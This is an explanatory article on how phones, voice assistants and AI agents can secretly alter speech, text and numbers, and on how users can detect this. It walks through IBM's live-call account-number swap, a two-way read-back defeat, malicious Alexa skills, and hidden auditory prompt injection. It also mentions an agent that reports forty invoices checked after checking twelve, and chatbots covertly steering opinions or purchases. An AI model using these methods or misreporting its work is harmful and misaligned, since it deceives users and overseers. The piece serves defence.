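# Deceptive audio and data manipulation by AI-controlled devices and how users can detect it

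## How a device stands between a person and a sound or a number

Deceptive audio and data manipulation means changing sounds, words or numbers as they pass through a device, without the knowledge of the person who relies on them. It can involve ordinary equipment such as phones, earphones, voice assistants and instruments with a screen, as well as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks and report on them. All of these process what they pass on, and AI lets them change it in more ways. Software can now turn a caller's speech into text during the call, change a word, and speak the result in a close copy of the caller's voice (voice cloning). Criminals can use this to steal, but phone companies also sell a technically similar service, and noise-removal software sometimes changes words by mistake. In each case, the listener may hear a clear, natural sentence.

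The *channel* is the path by which a sound, text or number reaches a person through a device. An *alteration* is any change on that path that nobody has disclosed to the person relying on it. Disclosure matters because the same operation can be welcome or harmful. A podcast editor who openly fixes a mispronounced word may use the same software as a fraudster who secretly changes one. *Partially Edited Audio* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys real recordings in which software has changed only some words or features, and it makes a similar distinction. Whether an edit took place is a technical question, but whether it does harm depends on consent and on what the listener assumed, which no detector can determine from the sound.

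### From a mouth to an ear

Suppose a nurse phones a patient and says, "Do not take the white tablets before Friday." Her voice moves the microphone's membrane, which produces a varying voltage, and a converter turns the voltage into a stream of numbers. Any program that handles these numbers can replace them with others.

A phone runs several such programs. The Android Open Source Project lists, from bottom to top, a driver next to the audio hardware, a hardware layer that gives different chips a common interface, a media server that runs the audio services, the framework through which apps ask for sound, and the app itself. The nurse's words pass up through these layers in her phone, cross the network, and pass down through similar layers to the patient's loudspeaker. Wireless earphones add one more small computer at the end. If a low layer in the nurse's phone alters the sound, every app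 above it receives the altered version and has no original to compare it with.

Noise removal can change words without anyone intending it. Simpler programs estimate which parts of the sound are noise and turn them down. Generative programs extract features from the noisy recording, predict what the clean speech should have been, and synthesise new speech from that prediction. When a passing lorry drowns out a word, the features carry little information about it, so the model guesses from what people usually say. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* that the output can then sound clean even though words are missing or have been replaced. Several of these researchers work at the phone maker Xiaomi, but this is research software whose designers are trying to reduce the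 fault, and it would be wrong to assume that every phone contains it.

Next the phone compresses the speech to save bandwidth. Neural-network compression can blur words too. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT-SE*, compressed and restored 2,620 clean recordings with several such systems and had a speech recogniser transcribe the results. The recogniser got 2.43% of words wrong on the originals, 2.64% after a system that used 6,000 bits per second, and 5.43% after one that used 900 bits per second. A machine's transcription errors are only a rough guide to what a person would mishear, but the extra errors came from compression alone.

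The network then carries the call in packets, each holding a short piece of sound, and some never arrive. Software on the receiving side can fill the gaps with invented speech. *UniPASE* (2026) reports that, on recordings missing 40% or more of their packets, this raised an automatic estimate of sound quality from 1.36 to 4.29 on a five-point scale and made the voice resemble the speaker's again. About 21% of the words were still wrong. A patient would have little reason to doubt a sentence containing these errors, because the crackling that normally warns of a bad line would be gone.

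Phone companies can also change speech inside the network itself, with no app on either phone. T-Mobile's *America's Best Network Unleashes Another World First* (2026) announced call translation that works on any phone and needs only one of the two people to be a customer. *Vodafone tests live network AI translation with Ericsson* (Daws, 2026) describes a trial in five European languages. In France, the operator Free launched a service in November 2026 that works with old landline phones and can clone the speaker's voice, according to TelecomTalk's *Free Mobile Launches Live Translation for Landline Calls* (2026). Free tells the other person that translation is running and lets them refuse it by pressing zero, so the translation itself is not an alteration in the sense used here. A mistake in the translation is different, because Free's general warning that errors, omissions and misread meanings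 can occur, reported in Clubic's *Free traduit désormais vos appels en direct dans 10 langues*, does not identify the sentence that went wrong.

Sometimes a person receives the sentence as text instead of sound. Deutsche Telekom's *AI for small and medium-sized businesses* (2026) presents a service that records a call in the mobile network, transcribes it, and sends a summary as a text message. The word "not" can also be lost in the transcription or the summary.

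### From a sensor to a screen

A number reaches the user through similar steps. A sensor produces a voltage, a converter turns it into a count, a formula turns the count into degrees or heartbeats, and an app displays the result, often after it has passed through a company's server. Software can change the value at every step after the converter.

The signal bars on a phone are a small, well-documented case. The phone's radio measures signal strength in dBm, a scale of negative numbers on which values nearer zero are stronger. Software sorts the measurement into a few levels, and the program that draws the screen shows the level as bars. A setting for network operators can raise the level before it is shown. Monk, who added the setting to Android's code in *Add config to artificially inflate number of bars*, describes it as treating every signal as "one bar higher" than it is. A later change,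 OmniROM's *Make sure we +1 the reported level*, shows that the screen software adds 1 to the level it receives from the radio side. Nick vs Networking's *Simple trick to increase coverage* found the setting switched on for AT&T and Verizon, and called it lying to users.

Google told Android Authority that most operators require the setting that adds a signal bar (*Android inflates your phone's signal strength, but for good reason*, 2025). It said the setting came in with a move from four bars to five, because a phone on the old scale could show no bars while it still had a usable signal. By Google's account, four out of four becomes five out of five, so a full signal still looks full, but zero out of four becomes one out of five, so the weakest signal looks better than before. Calling this lying seems too strong, since bars have never meant the same thing on different phones. But the screen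 doesn't show that a bar has been added, and a user who compares two phones by their bars could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Five kinds of alteration

| Kind | The nurse's sentence | A number |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing | "White" becomes "blue" | A medicine fridge at 11 °C shows 4 °C |
| Adding | "And double the dose after that" follows "Friday" | An hour without readings gets an invented one |
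| Leaving out | "Not" disappears | The day's one high reading drops out of the list |
| Re-voicing | The same words come out in her doctor's voice, or sound relaxed where she was urgent | Does not apply |
| Replaying | Last month's message plays as if it were today's | Yesterday's temperature appears as the current one |

A short edit is often enough to change what a recording conveys. Zhang and colleagues give the example of changing "I won the election" to "I stole the election", which replaces one word and leaves the rest of the recording real. They also count edits that change only the emotion, such as making "I'm fine" sound threatening. Faulty noise removal can change either the words or how they sound. *PASE* (2025) distinguishes linguistic hallucination, in which the words come out wrong, from acoustic hallucination, in which the speaker no longer sounds like the same person. A transcript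 would show the wrong word but not the changed voice. A replayed recording can keep every word and tone intact and mislead only about when the sound was made.

### Who or what is in control

The *controller* is whoever or whatever decides what the device presents. It may be the device's maker, a third-party app the user installed or, for a phone call, the company that runs the network. An intruder can take control through malicious software on the phone or a compromised calling service. An AI model is also a controller when it composes the words the user hears or reads.

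AI can play quite different roles here, and the word "deceptive" tends to blur them. Lee's *Audio-jacking* describes a demonstration at IBM in which a program changed the account number in a live phone call. In that case AI was an attacker's tool. A person chose the lie, and the models interpreted the conversation and generated the voice. When a noise remover guesses a drowned-out word incorrectly, an ordinary feature has made an error that nobody intended, and the device is otherwise working as designed. An AI agent that is asked to check forty invoices, checks twelve and reports forty is misreporting its own work. No intruder is involved, and an accurate version of the report may never have existed.

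These problems need different remedies. Removing the malicious software ends the attack, but the noise remover needs a better model or an off switch. A user can check the agent's report only against something the agent did not write, such as the invoices or a log that other software keeps. The user can do this without settling the hard question of whether such a model "intends" to mislead.

### Why asking again may not help

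A patient who finds the nurse's sentence odd will probably ask her to repeat it. That works if she misspoke, but if software on the call is changing her words, the repetition passes through the same software. In Lee's program, when the listener asked "Could you repeat it?", the language model inferred that "it" meant the account number and changed the answer as well. Reloading the page that shows the fridge at 4 °C has the same weakness, and so does asking an AI agent whether it is sure.

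It helps to have an *independent channel*, a second path to the same information that the suspected controller does not control. Login systems use this idea in out-of-band authentication, which TechTarget's *out-of-band authentication* explains as a further check through an unrelated means of communication. In a typical case, described in a security requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2014), the user opens a website over one network and receives a one-time password over the mobile network. This is meant to defeat an attacker who alters the traffic between the two sides. OWASP's *2.7.4 Out of band authenticators communicate over a secure independent channel* requires software to use such a path.

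Whether a check is independent depends on whom or what the user suspects. If a patient opens the website on the same phone that receives the password, an intruder who controls the phone has access to both, even though they use different networks. An ordinary phone call to the clinic may be enough if only the calling app is compromised, but if the phone itself is compromised, the patient needs someone else's phone or a visit. The same limit applies to signal bars. Android Authority points out that the settings menu gives the measured dBm value, which the extra bar does not change because it is added only to the icon. Checking that value would not protect against malicious software that controls the whole phone.

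The second path also has to lead to the real source. A patient who calls back on a number the suspect caller gave them may reach the same people on a different line.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a call or recording is "authentic" may want to know whether it comes from the right person or device, whether its content is unchanged, or whether its content is true. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, uses "authenticity" only for the question of origin. *Integrity* means that the content has not changed since a stated moment, and neither property guarantees that the content is true.

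If the nurse reads from another patient's chart, the advice is wrong even though she is the one speaking and every word arrives intact. An impostor with a cloned voice might read out the correct chart. If software cuts "not" from a genuine recording of the nurse, the remaining sound is still hers, so a voice comparison may find nothing wrong. Most technical checks, including watermarks and attestation, concern origin or integrity. Watermarks are hidden signals that software can find in audio, and attestation is a signed statement from a device's secure chip about the software it is running. To find out whether the advice is correct, the patient has to consult the chart or a pharmacist.

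A *hash* is a short code used to check a file's integrity. It is computed from the file and changes if any bit of the file changes. A toy version adds up the digits of a number, so 4127 gives 14. Changing the last digit to 8 gives 15, which reveals the change, but swapping the last two digits gives 4172, which still adds up to 14. Real hash functions mix the data so thoroughly that, in NIST's definition, finding two inputs with the same code is computationally infeasible. The check still depends on a trustworthy copy of the original hash, because an intruder who can replace both the file and the code printed beside it can make them match.

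A *digital signature* closes that gap. It is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Suppose the clinic signs the text "Do not take the white tablets before Friday". If someone deletes "not", the old signature no longer matches the text, and nobody without the clinic's secret key can make a new one. NIST notes that a signature does not protect against replay. The same message would still pass the check if someone sent it again next month, so the text should include a date. A signature also does not detect changes made before signing. If a noise remover has already turned "white" into "blue" in a recording that is then signed, the altered recording will pass the check.

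Where there is no hash or signature to check, a user can turn to a detector, software that estimates from the sound or data alone whether it has been altered. The user can also ask for the detector's *false positive rate*, the share of unaltered items that it wrongly flags. Even at a rate of 1%, someone who receives 1,000 genuine calls and one altered call in a year would get about ten false alarms and, at best, one correct warning, so roughly ten in eleven warnings would be wrong.

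## A phone call in which the account number is changed

In the phone call that Lee altered at IBM, one speaker said "my bank account is 1-2-3-4-5-6" and the other heard "my bank account is 1-2-hack". Lee's article, published in early 2024, seems to be the first clear public account of using a language model to change a few words of a live conversation and leave the rest alone. The basic idea is older. In *Wiretapping via Mimicry* (2014), Shirvanian and Saxena replaced spoken codes in internet calls with forged ones that imitated the speaker's voice.

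### How the demonstration worked

Lee's program sat between the two speakers and handled the call one sentence at a time. Speech recognition turned each sentence into text, and a language model checked whether it contained a bank account number. Most sentences did not, and for those the program played the speaker's real audio. When one did, the model rewrote it with a different number, and a speech synthesiser spoke the new version in the speaker's voice, which Lee had cloned beforehand. Phone companies openly use similar stages to translate calls.

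According to Lee, deciding what to change used to be the hard part. Shirvanian and Saxena's software searched for a fixed list of items, such as the ten digits or the phrases people use just before they read out a code. A language model uses the meaning of the conversation, so it can also pick out a number that a speaker introduces in an unexpected way. Lee spent most of the time on the more mundane problem of getting sound from the microphone to the models.

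An intruder would still need control of the call. Besides malicious software and a compromised calling service, Lee mentions phoning both victims and connecting them, which takes more skill at deceiving people. In *Injected and Leaked*, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) also used radio to insert cloned speech into a landline conversation in a private office from the hallway outside, but they give no success rate.

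The intruder also needs a sample of the speaker's voice. Shirvanian and Saxena needed just under three minutes of speech to imitate a voice in 2014, and Lee needed three seconds. Finally, the intruder needs a way to hide the delay. Lee's models ran on remote computers and took a few extra seconds, so the program inserted another phrase the speaker never said, "give me one second to look it up", before the false number.

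This shows that the stages work together, but not how often the method would succeed. The account did not exist, no money moved, and Lee reports no trial with unsuspecting people making real payments. A real payer would presumably have questioned the account number "1-2-hack". Lee suggests that the same method could change a blood type, a share order or a pilot's route, but tested none of these. Lee adds that conversations with set procedures would be harder to manipulate.

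### Why a few changed words are hard to notice

Suppose Alice phones Bob to tell him where to send a payment. An impostor with a clone of Alice's voice would have to imitate her for the whole call and answer Bob's questions. If software changes only the account number, Bob is talking to the real Alice, who remembers last week's dinner and knows the family code word. He can confirm her identity and still not know whether the number he heard is the one she said.

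The artificial part may last only a second or two, which gives a listener little to compare. Shirvanian and Saxena played 30 people short codes spliced together from a speaker's earlier recordings. The listeners accepted these as the familiar voice 78% of the time, but accepted genuine recordings with different background noise only 55% of the time. SPIES Lab's *Wiretapping via Mimicry*, a summary of this and later work by the same group, adds that automatic voice comparison also failed to detect the forgeries, and that shorter forgeries are harder for both people and machines to detect.

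### Delay as a clue

Ordinary calls leave little room for delay. *One-way transmission time* (2003), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, advises network planners to keep delay in one direction to 400 milliseconds or less, and warns that much shorter delays can affect a lively conversation. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) cites research showing that people normally leave less than a second between speakers, and that longer pauses begin to feel disruptive. Lee's program far exceeded these limits, which is why it used the filler phrase. Lee expected that enough nearby graphics processors would remove the problem.

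Some voice conversion software, which changes who seems to be speaking but keeps the words, is already fast enough. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of 77 milliseconds, and *MeanVC* (2025) reports 212 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. *Zero-VC* (2026) reports 20 milliseconds, but that figure is not quite comparable because it covers only the sound the program has to collect before it can start, not its computing time. Conversion alone cannot turn one account number into another, so it would help an impostor who does the talking but not a program that edits what Alice says.

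Changing the number requires every stage of Lee's program. The closest published timings come from voice agents, programs that hold spoken conversations by transcribing the caller, composing an answer and speaking it. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) describes one that starts to answer after about 755 milliseconds. *Voice-Light* (2026) reports a median of 758 milliseconds over 36 replies, the slowest of which took 1,652 milliseconds. Consumer products can take longer. In tests for *TASTE2* (2026), ChatGPT Voice took 1.06 seconds to answer after four seconds of speech and 2.24 seconds after a minute.

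The real wait may be somewhat longer than developers report. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) timed three agents from the listener's side and found that the software's own measurements understated the wait by 9% in one system and 22% in another.

Timings of this kind usually start when the speaker stops, but a program that works sentence by sentence, as Lee's did, must also wait for the sentence to finish. If Alice takes four seconds to give her account number and the software needs another 0.75 seconds, Bob hears her first word 4.75 seconds after she said it. Shirvanian and Saxena's program also collected sound before processing it, in three-second pieces, and took about 1.6 seconds to search each piece for digits. They count this as no delay because the program finished each piece before the next was ready, but the start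 of a piece would still reach the listener more than four and a half seconds late. Software could use shorter pieces, but it would then have to choose what to change before it had the end of the sentence.

Bob therefore has some reason to be suspicious if every answer comes late, or if a pause and a stock phrase come right before a number. Either can be innocent, since mobile connections lag and people look up their account numbers. A prompt answer is not much reassurance, because the software is now much faster.

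### Malware that sends the call to someone else

There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone stealing money by changing the words in a live call. Perhaps nobody has done it, or perhaps the victims thought it was an ordinary mistake. Alice would remember saying one number and Bob would remember hearing another, which also happens when no software has altered the call.

The nearest documented crime uses FakeCall, malicious software for Android phones that changes who answers a call. Paganini (2024) reported a new version in October 2024 in *New version of Android malware FakeCall redirects bank calls to scammers*. *Mishing in Motion*, an analysis by the mobile security company Zimperium, describes how it works. A fraudulent message leads the victim to install an app, which asks to become the phone's default app for calls. If the victim agrees, the app handles every incoming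 and outgoing call. When the victim dials the bank, FakeCall connects the call to the criminals and shows a copy of Android's call screen with the bank's real number. The criminals don't need to clone a voice, because few customers know the voice of the person who answers at their bank.

IBM's *PhantomCall unmasked* describes similar malware that poses as the Chrome browser and mainly targets Spain and the United Arab Emirates. The malware silently redirects calls and blocks legitimate incoming ones. A bank that noticed a strange payment and called the customer might not get through, and the customer would not see a missed call.

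Such a call can sound normal because nobody has altered the audio. If the customer reads a number back, the criminals will confirm it. Questions about recent payments may not expose them either, since FakeCall can also copy text messages and transmit what is on the screen. The customer's best chance to notice comes earlier, when an app that has no reason to make calls asks to become the default phone app. A customer who has already agreed to this can still find the current default in the phone's settings. If in doubt, the customer can call the bank from a different phone.

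### Reading the number back

Lee advises people who find a call odd to paraphrase and repeat what they heard. Axios' *IBM researchers use AI voices to hijack phone calls* repeated this advice and said that paraphrasing "will trip up the chatbots" because they struggle with basic conversational cues. This explanation was already doubtful in 2024, since Lee's own model could follow a vague request to repeat the number, and language models have become far better at following a conversation since then.

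Reading the number back does work against software that changes the sound in only one direction. If the software alters what Bob hears but not what he says, Alice will hear him read back the wrong number and will object. Lee gives no example of a read-back, so one might have exposed the IBM program too.

A program that controls both directions can pass this test. Say the thief's account number is 704815:

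| Step | What the speaker says | What the listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives her account number | 123456 | 704815 |
| Bob reads it back | 704815 | 123456 |
| Alice confirms | "Yes, that's right" | "Yes, that's right" |

The software doesn't need to alter Alice's confirmation, because she is genuinely confirming the number that reached her. Bob is now more confident than he was before he checked, and he types in 704815.

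Shirvanian and Saxena used this two-way swap against encrypted calls. Some calling apps show each user a short code. The two codes match unless an intruder has got between the phones, in which case they almost always differ. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, 2011), the specification of one such system, puts an intruder's chance of escaping notice at one in 65,536 for a 16-bit code. But the users compare the codes by reading them aloud over the same call, so an intruder can replace each spoken code with the one the listener expects. In Shirvanian and Saxena's example, one phone shows 39715 and the other 24641, yet each user hears the code on their own phone and accepts the call as secure. Zimmermann had warned against comparing codes with a robot voice, which an intruder could easily forge, and relied on a live human being instead, but voice cloning has since made human voices easier to forge too.

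### Questions that can still expose the change

Bob can ask Alice what the digits of her account number add up to, which is a better check than repeating the number. Hers add up to 21, and those of 704815 add up to 25. If the software lets her "21" through because it isn't an account number, Bob will see that something is wrong. The check would miss about 4% of randomly chosen substitutes, because their digits would also add up to 21. The check digits in many account numbers don't help here, because they catch typing errors and the thief's number is valid.

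Bob can also misread the number on purpose. He heard 704815, but he says 704819 and waits for Alice to correct him. If the software replaces any account number he says with 123456, she will hear her own number and say yes. Bob will then know that she agreed to a different number from the one he heard.

A capable model could defeat both tricks. The software has both account numbers, so it can work out a consistent false answer to any question that depends only on the number. It can change Alice's digit sum from "21" to "25", and it can turn Bob's deliberate mistake into 123459 so that Alice objects as he expects. Current models can do this. The extra steps take time, and in the Spanish negotiation tests an agent that had to call another program took 0.9 to 1.1 seconds longer to answer. But Bob would expect Alice to need a moment to add up six digits, so he would learn little from the pause.

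The account holder's name is a better check if it comes from outside the call. Some banks show the registered name when a customer enters an account number, and Bob should stop if he sees a stranger's name. Asking Alice over the phone whose name is on the account is a weaker check, because software can change a name as easily as a digit. Bob would notice if his sister seemed to bank under someone else's name, but he might not notice a changed name when paying a builder for the first time, because he may not know what the builder's company is called.

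### Confirming the number by another route

Bob can check the account number he heard against another source, such as an old invoice or a message Alice sends through a messaging app. If an intruder may control his whole phone, Bob should use a different device to read the message and look up the account holder's name.

If Alice's phone is changing the account number, it won't help for Bob to call her back from a neighbour's phone, because she will still answer on her own. When neither of them knows which phone is at fault, both should switch devices. For example, Alice can write from her laptop, and Bob can read the message on a tablet.

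Bob and Alice also need to confirm a small test payment outside the call. If Bob sends one euro and asks over the phone whether it arrived, the check depends on a single word, and Shirvanian and Saxena found a forged "yes" about as convincing as a forged code. Alice should check her bank statement on another device and use that device to tell Bob whether the payment arrived.

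## A voice assistant that rewords the news

Alice could correct Bob because she knew the right account number, but the journalist who wrote a headline isn't there to correct what a smart speaker reads out. In *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin*, Sharevski, Babin and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when software changes a few words of a headline before Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, reads it to the user.

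The experiment used a *skill*, Amazon's name for an add-on that an outside company or person writes for Alexa. When the user says "Alexa, tell me the news today", Amazon's computers pass the request to the skill developer's server, which sends back text for Alexa to read aloud. This skill took its news from OSHA, the US agency for workplace safety, and replaced certain words with others from a list. The listener still heard Alexa's usual voice, which is synthetic anyway, so a detector for synthetic speech would not have revealed the changes.

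The researchers collected 5,573 OSHA press releases and picked out 136 words worth replacing. Such releases repeat the same phrases, so a list made in advance will also fit future releases. A language model could now reword almost any news without a list.

### What the listeners heard and thought

The experiment took place in Chicago with 220 people, who believed they were trying out a new skill for workplace-safety news. Half of them, 110 people, heard three headlines in the original wording. The other 110 heard the same headlines with words replaced, as in these two:

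| Original | Reworded |
|---|---|
| "Rail Car Services faces major retribution of $130,000" | "Rail Car Services gets off easy with retribution of $130,000" |
| "The government fines New York manufacturer" | "The government gives a slap on the wrist to New York manufacturer" |

In the third headline, "punishes" became "penalizes", a minor change, and the companies, the violations and the $130,000 stayed the same. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how adequate the government's response was and whether it had benefited the workers and the companies.

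| Question | Effect size (r) | Women who agreed: original, reworded | Men who agreed: original, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the government's response adequate? | .512 | Over 80%, 25.6% | About 77%, 34.4% |
| Did the workers benefit? | .335 | 50.9%, 34.9% | 57.4%, 28.3% |
| Did the companies benefit? | .305 | 37.5%, 73.8% | 33.3%, 66.1% |

The effect size r is 0 when two groups answer alike and grows as their answers diverge. Researchers usually call 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. For the question about adequacy, the paper's figures imply that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the original headlines would give the government the better rating about 79% of the time, counting ties as half.

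Someone most likely swapped the ends of the paper's rating scale when writing up the study. The paper gives 1 as "extremely adequate" and 7 as "extremely inadequate", with an average of 4.76 for the original headlines and 2.5 for the reworded ones. On this scale, people who heard "slap on the wrist" were happier with the government's response, but the paper's text and percentages show the opposite. The averages for the other two questions conflict with the text in the same way. The percentages don't prove that the scale was swapped, because they come from the same answers, but the direction in the text is far more plausible.

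### How much the result can show

The substituted phrase "slap on the wrist" already means an inadequate punishment, so someone who heard it and then called the response inadequate may simply have understood the sentence. The ratings of who benefited are somewhat better evidence of influence, though "gets off easy" hints at those answers too, and the effects there were smaller. The original wording, "major retribution", was also quite strong, so the experiment compared harsh wording with lenient wording. Changing a neutral headline might have had less effect.

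The participants were a convenience sample, chosen because they were easy to recruit. Two-thirds were between 18 and 22, and 58% called themselves liberal. The researchers deliberately chose a subject that participants were unlikely to have views on already, and people may be harder to sway about news they follow closely. Participants gave their opinions straight after listening, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect would last even a few hours.

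The biggest gap for users who want to detect such changes is that nobody asked the participants to spot one, so we don't know how many would have found "gets off easy" an odd phrase for a government press release. Sharevski and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence.

They also suggest that moderate users of voice assistants make the best targets, because ratings of who benefited did not differ significantly among people who used an assistant most of the time. But there were only about 46 such people, split between two groups, which may have been too few to show a difference.

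### Whether Amazon's review would stop such a skill

Sharevski and colleagues ran their skill only in the laboratory and never submitted it to Amazon. They recommend that Amazon's reviewers look for skills that rearrange the words of a news feed. An earlier experiment suggests this would not be enough. Mitev, Miettinen and Sadeghi (2019), in *Alexa Lied to Me*, got a skill with a hidden harmful function into Amazon's store by presenting it as a source of statistics about YouTube channels. Amazon tests a skill before listing it, but the skill runs on the developer's own server, so the developer can change it after the test.

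Mitev and colleagues used their malicious skill and a compromised device near the smart speaker, such as a web camera, to alter the answers of other skills, including ones from well-known companies. The device kept Alexa from hearing the user's request, fetched the genuine answer, and passed a changed version to the malicious skill for Alexa to read out. In tests on ten popular skills and two for home security, the attack worked 75% of the time. Without interference, Alexa carried out the request correctly 87% of the time, so users who are used to occasional failures might not be suspicious of a few more.

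The researchers also built versions for a smart lock and a home alarm, in which Alexa would confirm that the door was locked when it was not. The user could discover this by trying the door. The "compromised device" was a laptop with an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, usually about 30 centimetres from Alexa, and loud background noise could defeat the attack. This is a 2019 laboratory result, and today's speakers may not have the same weakness. But outsiders can still interfere through sound. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues hid signals in recordings that redirected all 13 voice AI models they tested. Even when they did not know what the user would ask, their average success rates were 79% to 96% across six kinds of misbehaviour.

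### Why a listener has less to go on

A news page usually shows the publisher's name and a link to the full article, and readers can reread a phrase that seems strange. A spoken headline is over in a few seconds. The assistant may not name a source, and if it does, the listener can't click through to check the wording.

People also seem to be less critical of what they hear than of what they read. *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024) reports two online experiments in Germany with 399 and 398 people. Some participants read short answers laid out like search results, and others heard a smart speaker's voice read the same words. Some of the answers were wrong, including advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. On the whole, people found the spoken answers more credible. Errors and missing sources lowered credibility in both forms, but less in speech, especially among people who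 cared little about the topic.

Utz offers two explanations. The first is that talking to an assistant resembles a conversation, in which we normally assume the other person is telling the truth and don't ask for sources. The second is that speech is harder to process than text, and inconsistencies are easier to find in a text we can reread.

### Comparing the headline with the publisher's text

Sharevski and colleagues advise users to compare what the skill reads out with the publisher's online version, word for word. For example, a *New York Times* headline said that the US senator Bernie Sanders would "slow" his campaign pace after a heart attack, but the researchers' altered version said he would "keep" his pace after a "minor" heart attack.

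Checking the article's facts may not reveal the rewording. The article would confirm that the rail company had broken safety rules and faced a $130,000 penalty, just as Alexa had said. The researchers kept the facts intact so that a curious listener who read the press release would find no contradiction. To detect the change, the listener has to write down the headline as Alexa spoke it and compare the wording.

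A difference between the spoken headline and the published one doesn't prove tampering. Publishers sometimes use different headlines in their app, on their website and in print, and they may rewrite one that attracts few readers. A change from "punishes" to "penalizes", for example, isn't enough to accuse a skill. Several changes that all favour the same side are harder to explain as ordinary editing.

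A skill could also leave out news that its developer dislikes and read the rest accurately. Checking single headlines won't reveal the omission, so the listener would have to compare what the skill reads with the publisher's whole list. A browser extension can reword a web page in the same way while the address and the padlock symbol stay correct, so a listener who is concerned about this can check the list on another device.

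*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) made the same comparison on a large scale, using 13,777 news articles and the summaries of them by Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. The 41,331 summaries were broadly accurate, and they were less politically biased and less negative than the articles. That may well be an improvement, but someone who reads only the summaries could think that a newspaper is more moderate than it is. Summaries of phone notifications can also change the news, even when no attacker is involved.

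### When the assistant writes the answer itself

An assistant built on a language model can write an answer from scratch, so the user has no original headline to compare it with. Whoever runs the assistant can slant its answers with a hidden instruction.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, have perhaps best measured this effect. They asked 1,523 people in the United States whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, most participants discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes in a text chat. Some models had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others had to stay on topic but could otherwise answer naturally.

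The hidden instruction moved people's answers 10.6 percentage points further towards the model's side than a natural conversation did. Without the instruction, the researchers detected no effect, even though they had picked models with the strongest leanings on each topic. They recorded opinions immediately after the conversation and expect the effect of a single conversation to fade.

Speech may work differently from text. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 616 people in which UK participants talked aloud with a model about feminism for about ten minutes. Models that had to maintain a position moved opinions towards it, but a model with no assigned position also moved them, in a pro-feminist direction. The longer conversation or the topic could explain the difference from the text experiment as easily as the voice could.

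### Whether users notice a slant

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products. The 2,012 participants each chose an e-book to keep, and the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was instructed to promote them.

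When the chatbot also had to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people noticed any bias. Those who noticed could often say which books the chatbot had favoured. Most people missed the bias because they never became suspicious, and a pleasant, helpful conversation gave them little reason to be.

Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to make them harder to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults chatted with a model that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew it was a chatbot. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

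Warnings during the conversation can help too. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, gave some of their 488 participants a chat window that pointed out manipulative tactics and the chatbot's hidden aims. Those participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of participants without the warnings. Disclosure worked less well in the e-book experiment, where a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the share who chose a sponsored book only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could have been chance. Perhaps people don't much mind an advertisement for a book they would like to read.

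A company that secretly slants its assistant's answers is unlikely to publish its instructions, so a user may have to look for the slant in other ways, such as by asking another company's assistant the same question. Aldahoul and colleagues used other AI models to judge six sets of answers to 883 real political questions. The judges rated 80.8% of the answers from older OpenAI models as neutral, but only 64.4% of those from Mistral Large 3. A clear disagreement between two assistants is a good reason to look at the sources. Agreement is weaker evidence because two assistants can lean the same way. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones in all six sets.

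## Translations, transcripts and summaries that change what was said

Researchers designed the news skill in Chicago to change headlines. Phones, earphones and note-taking software also change people's words, as part of services their users ask for. A translation has to replace the speaker's words, and a summary has to drop most of them. When the software makes a mistake, the user usually takes it for something the speaker said.

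### From one language to another

Engadget's *How do translation earbuds actually work?* describes a chain of speech recognition, translation and synthetic speech. The program in IBM's altered phone call worked in much the same way, except that its middle step changed an account number instead of translating the text.

A mistake in an early step carries over into the later ones. Suppose a German pharmacist says "Nicht mit Milch einnehmen" ("Do not take with milk"). If the speech recogniser misses "nicht", the translation program receives a grammatical German sentence with the opposite meaning and translates it accurately. The synthetic voice then says "Take with milk" as clearly as any other sentence. A human interpreter who half-heard the word would probably ask the pharmacist to repeat it.

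Some manufacturers advertise 95% or 99% accuracy. Engadget calls this marketing hype, because such figures depend on near-perfect conditions that real conversations rarely offer. If 99% accuracy means that 99 of every 100 words are correct, a ten-minute conversation of 1,500 words would still contain 15 wrong words, and the user would not know which ones.

### A translation that sounds like the caller

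Google introduced Voice Translate, which translates phone calls, with its Pixel 10 phones in August 2025. The software runs on the phone itself and waits for a pause before it translates. Kugler (2025), in *9 ways AI makes Pixel 10 our most helpful phone yet*, describes the translated voice as sounding like each speaker's. Android Authority's *June Pixel Drop brings a Pixel 10-exclusive feature to the Pixel 10a* reports that Google extended the feature to the Pixel 10a in June 2026.

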